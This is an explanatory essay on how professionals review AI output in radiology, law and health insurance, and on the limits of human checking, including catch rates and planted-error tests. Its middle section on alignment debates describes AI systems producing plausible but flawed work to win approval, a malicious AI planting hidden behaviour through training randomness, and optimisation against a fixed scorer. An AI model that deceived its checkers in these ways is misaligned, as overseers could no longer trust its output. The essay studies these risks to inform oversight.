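# What professional review of AI output shows about the limits of human oversight

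## What it means for a professional to check AI output

In professional review of AI output, a trained person examines what an AI system has produced, such as a scan report, a legal brief or a proposed insurance decision, to find and correct its errors. Several licensed professions now do this daily. Radiology accounts for about three quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026, according to Knowable Magazine. In health insurance, a 2024 survey found that 84% of large insurers in 16 states used AI for some operational purpose, and 37% used it for prior authorization, the approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites both survey figures and adds that evidence on how well the tools work remains scarce.

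Review is one form of human oversight, which covers any arrangement in which people monitor, approve, correct or stop an AI system. A hospital that switches off a scan-reading tool after a run of bad results exercises human oversight even if nobody there rereads a scan. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter definition than most. It says oversight must be deliberate and assigned to named people, and is effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a person's presence in the process is little evidence of effective oversight by itself.

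People worried about advanced AI look at these professions because the reviewers are trained, licensed and liable, so their failures and successes are evidence about human checking in general. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) puts clinical medicine and law at the least eroded end of a four-stage scale of checking, on the grounds that skipping checks can harm patients or lead to court sanctions. Extending the lesson to systems more capable than their reviewers requires further assumptions.

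### A radiologist and a scan

Some radiology tools highlight regions of a head CT scan that may contain bleeding and attach a probability score. The radiologist interprets the marked scan and decides what should happen to the patient. Checking the tool's output means looking closely at each marked region and also searching the rest of the scan for anything the tool missed, as if there were no tool.

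Other tools draft the report. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied one in live use across a 12-hospital system. As soon as an X-ray is complete, a server collects the image, an earlier image for comparison and the reason for the examination. The model writes a draft in a median of three seconds, and it appears in a template in the radiologists' usual dictation software. The radiologist looks at the image, reads the clinical history, edits the draft and finalizes the report, which other clinicians then act on. Huang and colleagues compare this to a senior doctor correcting a trainee's report.

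The editing was substantial. For chest X-rays the median number of word changes came to 31% of the draft's length, and for other X-rays to 63%. (These are changes of any kind, including changes of style, so they do not measure corrected errors.)

In a cruder setup, described in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, the model runs on a separate computer and sends back a report, which the radiologist pastes into the reporting program and then edits. Under the study's standard procedure, a junior physician drafts the report, and a senior physician reviews it and releases it by signing it electronically.

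A radiologist verifying a draft has most of the material on one workstation: the image, the earlier image and the patient's history. Radiologists may still disagree about the image. In the study by Huang et al., peers who rated a sample of the reports agreed unanimously on clinical accuracy in only 61.4% of cases. The ground truth, which is the correct answer used to score both the output and the review, may have to come from a later scan or a biopsy. If the report is wrong and harms the patient, the radiologist who signed it ordinarily faces the malpractice claim, often together with the hospital. The software maker's share of the liability is less settled.

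### A lawyer and a court filing

A lawyer asks an AI tool to write all or part of a brief. The tool returns paragraphs of argument with case names, page references and quotations from judges. A false citation in this text looks the same as a true one. The lawyer edits the text, signs it and files it.

In the California Court of Appeal case *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), for example, a brief attributed a two-sentence passage about repeated motions for summary judgment (requests to decide a case without a trial) to a real 2011 decision, *Schimmel v. Levin*, and cited page numbers. The passage reads like a judge's prose, but *Schimmel* never mentions summary judgment, and the Court of Appeal knew of no case that contains those words.

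The lawyer has to leave the draft and look up the cited decision to check whether it exists, contains the quoted words, and supports the point. The briefs in *Noland* failed each of these checks at least once. A search of a legal database can show in seconds whether a decision exists, but checking whether it supports the point may require reading the whole opinion. The generator-verifier gap (the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and checking one) therefore varies from item to item, even within one document.

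A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a paper to a US federal court certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have or will likely have evidence behind them. The drafters' notes, printed with the rule in the U.S. Code (2022), describe this responsibility as "nondelegable", and the lawyer's firm normally shares it. State courts have their own rules. In *Noland*, the court fined the lawyer, sent its opinion to the State Bar and warned that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified". The court rejected the lawyer's excuse that he did not know AI could fabricate authorities, according to a case note by TDCAA (2025), an association of Texas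 prosecutors.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because the penalty for skipping the check is worse than the work of doing it. Its evidence is a set of sanctions and court orders, which show that the penalty exists but not how many lawyers respond to it.

### An insurer's doctor and a proposed denial

Health insurers use utilization review to decide whether to pay for care a patient's doctor has recommended. In the older process, a nurse screens a claim, then a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, reviews it. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, sometimes more than paying the bill.

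ProPublica's investigation of Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, described a system that shortens doctors' review of claims. The system is called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for each illness. A program compares each claim with the list and sends mismatches to a medical director as proposed denials, which the director signs electronically in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty took ten seconds. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that it had built the system to speed up payment. PXDX is more than a decade old and much simpler than current AI, but it puts the doctor in the same position as a newer tool would, signing off on decisions proposed by software.

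According to the former employees, the directors saw no patient records. Newer tools can show reviewers more, since they collect evidence from the patient's file and summarize it. But Mello and colleagues warn that the summary may give reviewers an idea of the "right" answer before they have looked at anything else. They recommend that in complex cases a medical professional judge the request without a summary.

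To verify a proposed denial, the doctor would have to open the patient's record, read the treating doctor's reasons and compare them with the insurer's coverage policy. Reading the record doesn't guarantee a right answer. In a case ProPublica followed, Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, citing records that showed no earlier deficiency. An independent doctor then reviewed the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

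Responsibility for a wrong denial is harder to settle in health insurance than in radiology or law. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) lets only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The written notice to the physician must give the name and telephone number of the professional responsible for the denial. Many Americans, however, have coverage through an employer under ERISA, a federal benefits law. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, calls ERISA's remedies "notoriously limited" and notes that it overrides much state law. A patient may therefore know which doctor denied the claim and still receive little compensation.

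### Review and sign-off

A person signs off on output by formally approving it and taking responsibility for it, whether or not they reviewed it. A radiologist who compares each line of a draft with the image and then signs it has both reviewed it and signed off. A medical director who submits fifty denials in ten seconds has signed off without reviewing them. A paralegal who looks up every citation in a brief has reviewed it, but someone else will sign off.

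An earlier version of Rule 11 said that a signature certified that the signer had read the document. The drafters deleted that sentence in 1993 as unnecessary, since the duty to make a reasonable inquiry "obviously" requires reading. *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) observes that lawyers often sign court documents without considering what the act means. The signature also doesn't promise that the document is free of error. Under the notes in the U.S. Code, a court should ask what it was reasonable for the signer to believe at the time, which may depend on how much time the lawyer had and whether the lawyer had to rely on a client or on other counsel.

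Insurance regulators make the same distinction. Maryland's regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who was truly "rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law, which calls for an objective and flexible evaluation of each case. A signature is usually easier to record than the review before it, so a file full of approvals is weak evidence that anyone examined the cases. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

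### Catch rate, escape rate and automation bias

The catch rate is the share of errors in AI output that the reviewer finds and corrects, and the escape rate is the share that remains after review. If an AI-drafted brief contains 20 false citations and the lawyer removes 15, the catch rate is 75% and the escape rate is 25%, with five false citations reaching the court. The number of errors in the finished work depends on both the escape rate and the number of errors the AI made.

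Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of one's own examination, whether the machine flags something or flags nothing. For example, a radiologist might miss bleeding on a brain scan because a tool left it unmarked, even though they would have noticed it on an ordinary reading. Knowable Magazine and some researchers call this second kind of error "automation complacency", but the broader usage of "automation bias" covers both. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and chief medical AI officer at the company Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told the magazine that in either case the AI changes the radiologist's level of suspicion without the radiologist realizing it. Good tools make the problem harder to notice because most of their output is correct and the reviewer has to find the rare error.

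### Every item, exceptions or samples

Arrangements for oversight also differ in how much of the output a person looks at.

Some rules require a person to approve every item before it takes effect. California requires this for denials of medical necessity, and the *Noland* court requires it for citations. Checking every item gives the reviewer a chance to stop each error before it does harm, but the work grows with the number of items. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PXDX, told ProPublica that manually reviewing every rejection would require hiring many more medical directors.

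A person may instead watch for exceptions, letting the system run and stepping in when something looks wrong or the software raises a flag. A reviewer who relies on flags will miss any problem the software fails to flag. Huang and colleagues tested a program that searched draft reports for unexpected pneumothorax, a dangerous leak of air around the lung, and ran it silently while radiologists read every image as usual. It flagged 78 of 97,651 X-rays. The radiologists' final reports contained 33 cases that met the criteria for an urgent call, and the program had flagged 24 of them. If people had opened only the flagged images, nobody would have read the other nine, though in eight of those the radiologist had described the finding as small, suspected or uncertain.

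Auditing samples means examining a selection of the output, usually after it has taken effect. Huang and colleagues drew 800 X-ray reports at random, half written with an AI draft and half without, and had radiologists rate them without knowing who had written each one or whether the writer had used an AI draft. An audit like this comes too late to help a patient whose report was wrong, but it can be used to estimate how often reports are wrong, including those nobody reopened.

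A hospital can combine these arrangements, and the same radiologist may correct one patient's report and also alert the people who maintain the tool to a pattern of mistakes. Kottler tracks how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. If a tool is right 95% of the time and a radiologist accepts its result in 99 cases out of 100, she talks to that radiologist. If the tool is as accurate on that radiologist's cases as it is overall, five of the 100 results should be wrong, so a radiologist who rejected only one accepted at least four errors.

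## When checking costs less than producing

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem takes, gives the clearest account of why checking can be easier than producing. Suppose someone has a list of 50 very large numbers and wants to know whether some of them add up to a given total. Trying every combination takes about a quadrillion sums. There are faster methods, but the work in every known one still grows exponentially with the length of the list. Checking a proposed combination, however, takes at most 49 additions.

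This problem belongs to a class called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the proof is the combination. The problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time make up the class P, which lies inside NP. Most computer scientists believe NP contains problems outside P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, those problems have a generator-verifier gap that no method can close.

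Problems in NP are guaranteed to have quickly checkable proofs only for "yes" answers. If no combination reaches the total, there is no known kind of short proof that would show this for every such list.

### Wentworth's halting program

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that this is weak evidence about checking in general, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the problem of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is easy, since a program that prints one word and stops will do. But checking a solution is impossible in general, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

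*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves a similar result about AI. No universal procedure can certify that a sufficiently expressive AI system behaves safely and do so infallibly, completely and with a practical amount of computation.

The usual reply is that a reviewer has to check only the particular output they receive. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, points out that if he asks for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one he receives does, he can send it back and ask for a clearer one. The reviewer then rejects some good work, which gives up the completeness that the impossibility theorem requires. When the question is fixed, a checker can also ignore the proposed answer and solve the problem directly, so checking never has to take more work than solving. This limit doesn't apply to the halting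 example, because the writer may choose any program and the checker has to deal with whatever arrives. A lawyer reading an AI-drafted brief is closer to that checker than to someone adding up 49 numbers.

Wentworth thinks checking is hardest when an adversary looks for outputs that will fool the checker. In his view, reviewing a scientific paper looks easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. Christiano agrees that certifying arbitrary software as secure is much harder than writing secure software, but he distinguishes finding a flaw from confirming one. Someone who claims a program has a security hole can point to the line and show the attack, and other AI systems could search for the flaws. After looking at some results from a contest for writing innocent-looking code with hidden malicious behaviour, he thought laypeople could quickly recognize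 the tricks once somebody pointed them out.

Wentworth answered that people would usually fail to notice the worst examples, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. He also cited juries, which often reach the wrong verdict even after hearing one lawyer point out the flaws in another's argument. Christiano replied that researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognize, and can settle disputes by carrying out the attack. That test works for software but has no equivalent for a disputed insurance denial, so Christiano's best evidence comes from a field where the ground truth is unusually easy to get.

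### Leike's claim and Christiano's qualifications

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation. He called this "a very general principle that holds across many domains". He included alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, among those domains. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and companies can judge employees with far less effort than the jobs take.

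His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12 (four reviewers at three hours each). Yet when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on acceptance 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and because both committees can accept the same bad paper. Still, the reviewers clearly learned something about the papers in those 12 hours.

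Leike names exceptions to the claim that checking is easier than producing. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a scribble is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need a laboratory to check the contents, and the market is full of poor products. He also warns that material built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden behaviour in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it when reading the training code. If a reviewer is afraid to run suspicious code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Leike said checking is easier "for a lot of tasks that we care about, including alignment research".

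In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike (2023) argued from how people already work that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. If it weren't, anyone with a good idea would struggle to convince the rest, and everybody would have to discover it separately. He also raised an objection: human researchers mostly make honest mistakes, whereas an AI system rewarded for winning approval may come up with proposals that look good but contain flaws people can't find. He said a core difficulty is knowing which proposals people can evaluate, even with help.

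Christiano thinks evaluation is far easier than generation in mathematics, physics and computer science, but not much easier in fields that rely on complicated judgments. He places alignment research somewhere in between, with large differences between its branches. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* also starts from the idea that some parts of the field are easier to evaluate than others. Christiano says that in a short evaluation, fooling the judge is obviously easier than doing good work. When the judge has more time and informed critics are pointing out holes, he expects doing good work to become easier than fooling the judge quite quickly, depending on the kind of work.

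Wentworth has a counting argument against this. Of all the ten-page proposals that would look good to a human judge, only a tiny fraction are good, so a system that selects for looking good will almost always deliver a bad one. Christiano replied that the same argument applies to proposals by people, however capable the judge is, so it must leave out whatever makes human research work. Wentworth answered that people can trust the thinking behind their own proposals, not only the finished text. They ended up disagreeing about whether improving evaluation helps much before it is nearly perfect.

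A simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) bears on that disagreement. It generates many candidate answers and keeps the one that an imperfect checker scores highest. With 4,096 candidates and a checker whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the selection achieves 50.2% of the improvement that a perfect checker would give. Mediocre checking can therefore help a lot, as Christiano would expect, at least when the checker's mistakes are random. The mistakes may stop being random if a system trains against the checker. The paper cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which a model trained against a fixed, learned scorer, and its score kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* concludes that human raters also fail under enough of this pressure, though the experiment didn't test people.

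### Three checks on one brief

In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper about university mathematics, Osano (2026) calls a check bounded if it confirms an answer with little effort and without reconstructing the work. A student who can't solve an equation can still substitute a proposed solution and see whether the two sides match. An unbounded check, such as deciding whether a model suits the problem it describes, requires essentially the same competence as doing the work, and can require more because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

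A lawyer reviewing an AI-drafted brief first checks that the cited cases exist by typing each name and reference into a legal database and comparing the result. At one minute each, 20 citations take 20 minutes. An assistant with no legal training could do this, or a program could. The check is bounded because the time it takes doesn't depend on how subtle the argument is or how the AI arrived at it.

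The lawyer must also find out whether each case supports the point. To do this, the lawyer reads the opinion, separates what the court decided from what it mentioned in passing, and compares the facts with the client's. If this takes half an hour per case, the 20 citations take ten hours. The work is still limited, because the lawyer knows from the citations what to read. But it requires legal judgment, and two competent lawyers may disagree about the result. This check doesn't quite fit either of Osano's two categories. It usually takes less work than writing the brief, but the checker needs much of the same training.

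Finally, the brief may have left out something important, such as a recent decision that goes against the client, and nothing on the page would show it. To be confident that no important case is missing, the lawyer has to search the law on the question much as if there were no draft, which is most of the research the AI was meant to save. This resembles the list of numbers when no combination reaches the total, because no single document can prove that the brief is complete. One missing case is enough to prove that it is incomplete, and a judge can confirm this by reading the case when the opposing lawyer hands it over.

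Language models show a similar weakness. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that models asked to list every acceptable answer to a task silently left some out. The paper argues that judging a given item is a matter of recognition, while making the list requires producing the items from scratch. A radiologist with a marked head scan does both, judging the marked regions and listing any findings in the rest.

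### How much a fixed staff can examine

Even a cheap check takes some time, and the time adds up. The number of items a staff can examine is:

items examined = reviewers × hours per reviewer × 60 ÷ minutes per item

Four reviewers with six hours a day each, who need 12 minutes per item, can examine 120 items a day. If the AI produces 120 items, they can look at all of them. At 240 items they can examine half, and at 1,200 a tenth. Suppose they catch 80% of the errors in the items they examine, and that errors are spread evenly. The catch rate over the whole output then falls from 80% to 40% to 8%, although no reviewer has become any worse. (Reviewers who can guess which items are risky will do better than this.)

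A manager can nominally keep the examined share at 100% by cutting the time for each item. With 1,200 items, the same four people have 72 seconds for each. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that when decisions arrive much faster than people can verify them, approval is still formally required but rests increasingly on proxy signals instead of understanding. This argument is theoretical, but patent offices provide some evidence of what happens when reviewers have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours allotted to each application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

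Naito also calculates how long extra staff would delay the overload. If review work grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling capacity delays it by only 2.6 years, because the work doubles in that time. A permanent 95% cut in the workload delays it by 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time remaining. Naito calls the capacity constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits it to settings where anyone can submit, such as patent offices, courts and academic journals. A hospital with a fixed medical staff may avoid the overload, since the number of scans to read depends on its patients, not on the software. A lawyer can likewise decide how many briefs to file, but the judge who receives them has no control over how many arrive.

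*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) extends the arithmetic to cases where software does part of the checking. If a program can check 20% of the output and people have time for half of the rest, the checked share is 20% plus half of 80%, or 60%. If the volume doubles, people can cover only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 40%. If a program can check everything, the share stays at 100% whatever the volume. The bounded checks in a brief can therefore most easily keep up with more output.

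Human capacity isn't always fixed either. Gan found that ICLR, another large AI conference, has kept up about four reviews per paper since 2021, even as submissions grew. However, since 2022 the reviews have become shorter and the reviewers less confident. Some of the extra capacity may not be human, since Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026. So reviewers probably examined papers less thoroughly, even though the number of reviews per paper held steady.

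### An economic model of verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem to a whole economy. They compare two costs for each task. The cost to automate a task falls as computing power grows. The cost to verify the result is:

cost to verify = checker's wage × feedback delay ÷ checker's experience

Feedback delay is how long it takes to find out whether a result is good, from milliseconds for a programming error to years for an investment. A firm automates a task when AI costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than what it is willing to spend on safety. The "verifiable share" is the fraction of all tasks that meet both conditions. Catalini and colleagues predict that this share will shrink as AI advances, leaving a growing amount of work that firms can automate cheaply but can't afford to check.

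The equations don't produce this result from better AI alone. Suppose AI is cheaper than people for 50% of tasks, and firms can afford to check 60% of tasks, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. Then 30% of all tasks are both automated and checkable, and 20% are automated and uncheckable. If AI becomes cheaper for every task, these figures rise to 60% and 40%. The uncheckable share doubles, which is a real concern, but so does the checkable share. The checkable fraction of automated tasks stays at 60%. It would fall if the tasks that AI takes over last were also the hardest to check, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the model.

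The verifiable share shrinks in the model because people lose experience. Catalini and colleagues assume that workers learn to check by doing routine work, which AI then takes away. In the long run, experience equals the time spent on routine work and deliberate practice, divided by the rate at which skill fades. If people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and skill fades at 10% a year, experience settles at 5. If routine work falls to 10% of their time, experience settles at 2, and every check costs two and a half times as much.

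The evidence for this mechanism is thin so far. Gan cites other economists' finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to others after late 2022. But Gan's own test on entry-age workers found no effect, and a loss of skilled evaluators would take years to show up. Osano worries about the same loss among mathematics students but leaves open whether people must learn to produce work by hand before they can check it.

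A further problem is that the main model holds the checker's wage fixed, so more experience makes checking cheaper. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let wages rise faster than experience, which makes expert checking more expensive. The same equation implies that losing experience makes checking cheaper, which reverses the mechanism behind the shrinking share. Which version is more accurate depends on how expert wages respond to experience, which the paper doesn't estimate.

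The formula also leaves out volume. It gives the same cost per task however many results are waiting, so it can't represent the overloaded staff of four reviewers. Yet according to a later passage, the growing volume of AI work will force the verifiable share to zero. In the core model, the share approaches the fraction of tasks that people can afford to check, which was 60% in the example above. It could fall to zero only if the model included a limit on total reviewing hours or a continuing loss of experience.

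*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of how firms will buy and combine AI services, notes that if verification is hard only because nobody has invested in tools for it, it should get easier as the tools improve. Catalini and colleagues also allow for this, but they warn against using AI to check AI, because both may make mistakes on the same items. They represent this risk with a large penalty, which they assume rather than measure.

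### The gap inside a language model

Researchers have measured whether language models are better at checking answers than at giving them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap between checking and producing. A factual gap is the difference between recognizing a fact and recalling it. The problem with 50 numbers is an example of a computational gap. A reader who admires Shakespeare's prose but can't write it has an aesthetic gap.

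Researchers studied the gap between checking facts and producing them using 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. They trained eight open models from four families on paraphrases of these facts, then asked each model to supply the answer, accept the correct answer and reject a wrong one. The models learned to verify answers before they learned to produce them. At some points they verified well above chance while almost never producing the right answer. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to answer collapsed, while the ability to verify declined more slowly. Commercial models showed a similar pattern in tests on old stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, and the gap depended on how much had been written about the events.

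The models were unreliable checkers despite the gap. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one too. A checker like this would approve an outdated statement as readily as a current one. The size of the gap also depends on the wrong answers in the test, since rejecting "banana" as the capital of France is much easier than rejecting "London".

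Results on reasoning problems are less favourable. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gain little from checking their own solutions, because they tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. Checking across model families helped more. Stronger models were less effective at checking themselves and more effective at checking other families. The penalty that Catalini and colleagues assume therefore has some basis, but its size depends on which model checks which. Checking is usually easier than producing, but *Judging Is Not Enumerating* cites a study in which models were better at writing the expected results for software tests than at telling which of those results were correct.

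None of these measurements directly shows how well a person can check a model. When a model recognizes an answer that it can't produce, both abilities draw on the same training. The models in the experiment by Davidson and colleagues could recognize the cure for the invented disease because they had read about it. A doctor who had never seen those sentences couldn't tell the right cure from a wrong one, however large the gap between what the model can recognize and what it can produce. People are also slower, taking minutes for a check that a model computes in a fraction of a second.

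But people have advantages that a model checking itself lacks. A lawyer can open the cited decision, and a radiologist can examine the patient or order another scan. They also learned from different material than the model did, so they may make mistakes on different items, at least until they read its answer and start to rely on it.

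## How missed errors are counted

A radiologist who corrects 15 mistakes in a week of AI-drafted reports can count the corrections. To calculate a catch rate, the hospital also needs to know how many mistakes the drafts contained, including those the radiologist missed. The radiologist can't supply that number, because they would have corrected any mistake they noticed. The hospital therefore can't tell from its records whether the radiologist caught 15 of 16 mistakes (94%) or 15 of 60 (25%).

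Reviewers' own impressions are a poor guide to how much they miss. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which experienced legal practitioners used keyword searches to find relevant documents in a collection they knew well. The practitioners believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, but the true figure was about 20%. Asking people whether they check AI output doesn't help much either, because their answers don't show how many mistakes they find. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of the US public in which about three quarters of those who answered the question said they check at least some of the time.

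### From draft errors to escaped errors

The number of errors that get through review is:

escaped errors = volume × draft error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an insurer's software drafts 10,000 letters a month and 7% of them are wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the 700 wrong letters, so 280 go out. The insurer then installs a better system that drafts 100,000 letters a month, of which 1%, or 1,000, are wrong. The reviewers have less time for each letter and rarely see an error, so they now catch only 30%, and 700 wrong letters go out. The residual error rate has fallen from 2.8% to 0.7%, which makes any one customer a quarter as likely to get a wrong letter, but two and a half times as many customers get one.

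The insurer's reviewers corrected 420 letters under the old system and only 300 under the new one, so its correction log would appear to show an improvement. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they observe, and the number observed is volume × draft error rate × catch rate. Halving the catch rate lowers that number as much as halving the AI's error rate, and an insurer whose reviewers had stopped reading would record no errors.

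### Planted errors

A tester can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by putting, say, 50 known mistakes into the drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. Some high-risk sectors already do this routinely. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results only the tester knows. Medical researchers use the same idea when they give doctors deliberately wrong AI advice.

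Planting known errors is the only method that measures the catch rate directly, but it does so only for the planted errors, and real errors may be harder to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake, so the pooled catch rate would have been 100% if Litvak had only inserted mistakes. Nobody knows how the mix of errors in the test compares with the mix in real papers.

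Planted errors usually make reviewers look better than they are. Pistillo and colleagues think such tests plausibly overstate how well reviewers detect real errors, because people who suspect a test behave differently. Testers also tend to plant errors more densely than they occur in practice, to get a result in a reasonable time, and reviewers who keep finding errors have a reason to keep looking. Planted errors can also make reviewers look worse than they are, if the errors are unusually subtle or if volunteers in an experiment take less care than they would with a real patient.

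Reviewers may also be most likely to believe the mistakes that the AI makes itself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI in software security, proposes testing this by comparing how often a checker misses independently planted flaws and how often it misses the AI's own. If reviewers miss 20% of planted flaws and 40% of the AI's own, a test with only planted flaws would understate the escape rate by half. The comparison requires someone to find the AI's own flaws by another method first. The paper also calls for matched items without flaws, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. These items show how often reviewers raise false alarms, which Litvak's test didn't count.

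### Blind second review

A second qualified person can review the same finished item without seeing the first reviewer's decision. This finds the kinds of errors that actually occur, at their actual rate. Strictly, it measures disagreement between the reviewers. To measure error, someone must either treat the second reviewer's answer as correct or send disagreements to a third reviewer.

Errors that both reviewers miss are not counted, which makes the escape rate look too low. The second reviewer's mistakes can raise it, because they look like mistakes by the first. It is hard to know how far to trust the second reviewer, even when that person is an expert. Redgrave LLP, a US law firm, compared an AI tool with a team of human reviewers on about 45,000 documents from a public archive. A single expert, working blind, classified a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. The researchers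 then showed him the AI's reasoning for documents he had marked as not relevant. He changed his mind about ten and moved six more to "borderline".

*Gen AI TAR*, Cameron's commentary on the study, concludes that the expert had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Alternatively, the AI's reasoning may have persuaded him to accept some wrong answers. The study had no second expert to determine which had happened, and it didn't test whether the AI's reasoning could also persuade him to reject documents he had marked as relevant.

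Blinding matters because a second reviewer who knows the first answer may be inclined to agree with it, which makes the escape rate look lower than it is. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that validators first classify the documents blind, then review every conflict with the original decision and log each answer they change. The second pass lets validators correct slips, and the log preserves their independent judgments.

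### Later outcomes, appeals and opponents

Some missed errors come to light later, as when a patient returns with a cancer that a radiologist didn't report, or a program crashes after a programmer has approved the code. Screening programmes therefore count "interval cancers", which are found between one screening and the next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes something similar for AI companies. For each piece of AI-generated research work, they would record whether a person reviewed it, what defects turned up, how severe they were, and whether they turned up during review, after review or once the work was in use.

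If reviewers find 40 defects and another 10 surface in the following year, the catch rate looks like 80%. That figure is usually too high, because more defects may surface later and some never will. If no doctor acts on a wrong statement in a report, for example, the error may leave no trace. Later outcomes can also make reviewers look worse than they were, because a tumour that shows up after a year may have been too small to see on the original scan. To find out, someone has to reread that scan, preferably mixed in with scans from healthy patients so that they don't know what to expect.

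Appeal data include only decisions that somebody contested. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, of which 1,000 are wrong. Only 100 patients appeal, mostly those with strong cases, and the appeal body correctly reverses 60 of the denials. The reversal rate is 60%, six times the true error rate of 10%, but the reversals correct only 6% of the wrong denials. Appeal data can therefore overstate the error rate while understating the number of errors. They also omit claims that the insurer wrongly paid, because patients don't appeal those.

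A reversal may also rest on evidence that the original reviewer never had, so it doesn't necessarily show that the reviewer was careless. A decision upheld on appeal may still be wrong. Cigna upheld its denial of Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test on internal appeal, for example, so a count that stopped there would have treated the denial as correct.

An opponent has a stronger motive to search than an auditor and can be particularly good at finding what is missing. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article published by ACEDS, an association for legal document discovery specialists, describes how lawyers can use AI to check the documents the other side hands over. They can look for unexplained gaps in dates, attachments that an email mentions but nobody supplied, and documents in public filings that should also have been in the collection. These are omissions, the kind of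 error that all the systems in Litvak's test sometimes missed together.

Opponents search only where there is something to gain, and only as far as their budget allows. They keep quiet about mistakes that help their own side, and some of the errors they allege aren't errors. A database of court cases involving fabricated citations gives a minimum count, because it contains only the fabrications that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. A rise in recorded cases could mean that lawyers are filing more false citations or that judges and opponents have started to look for them.

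### Sampling the discarded pile

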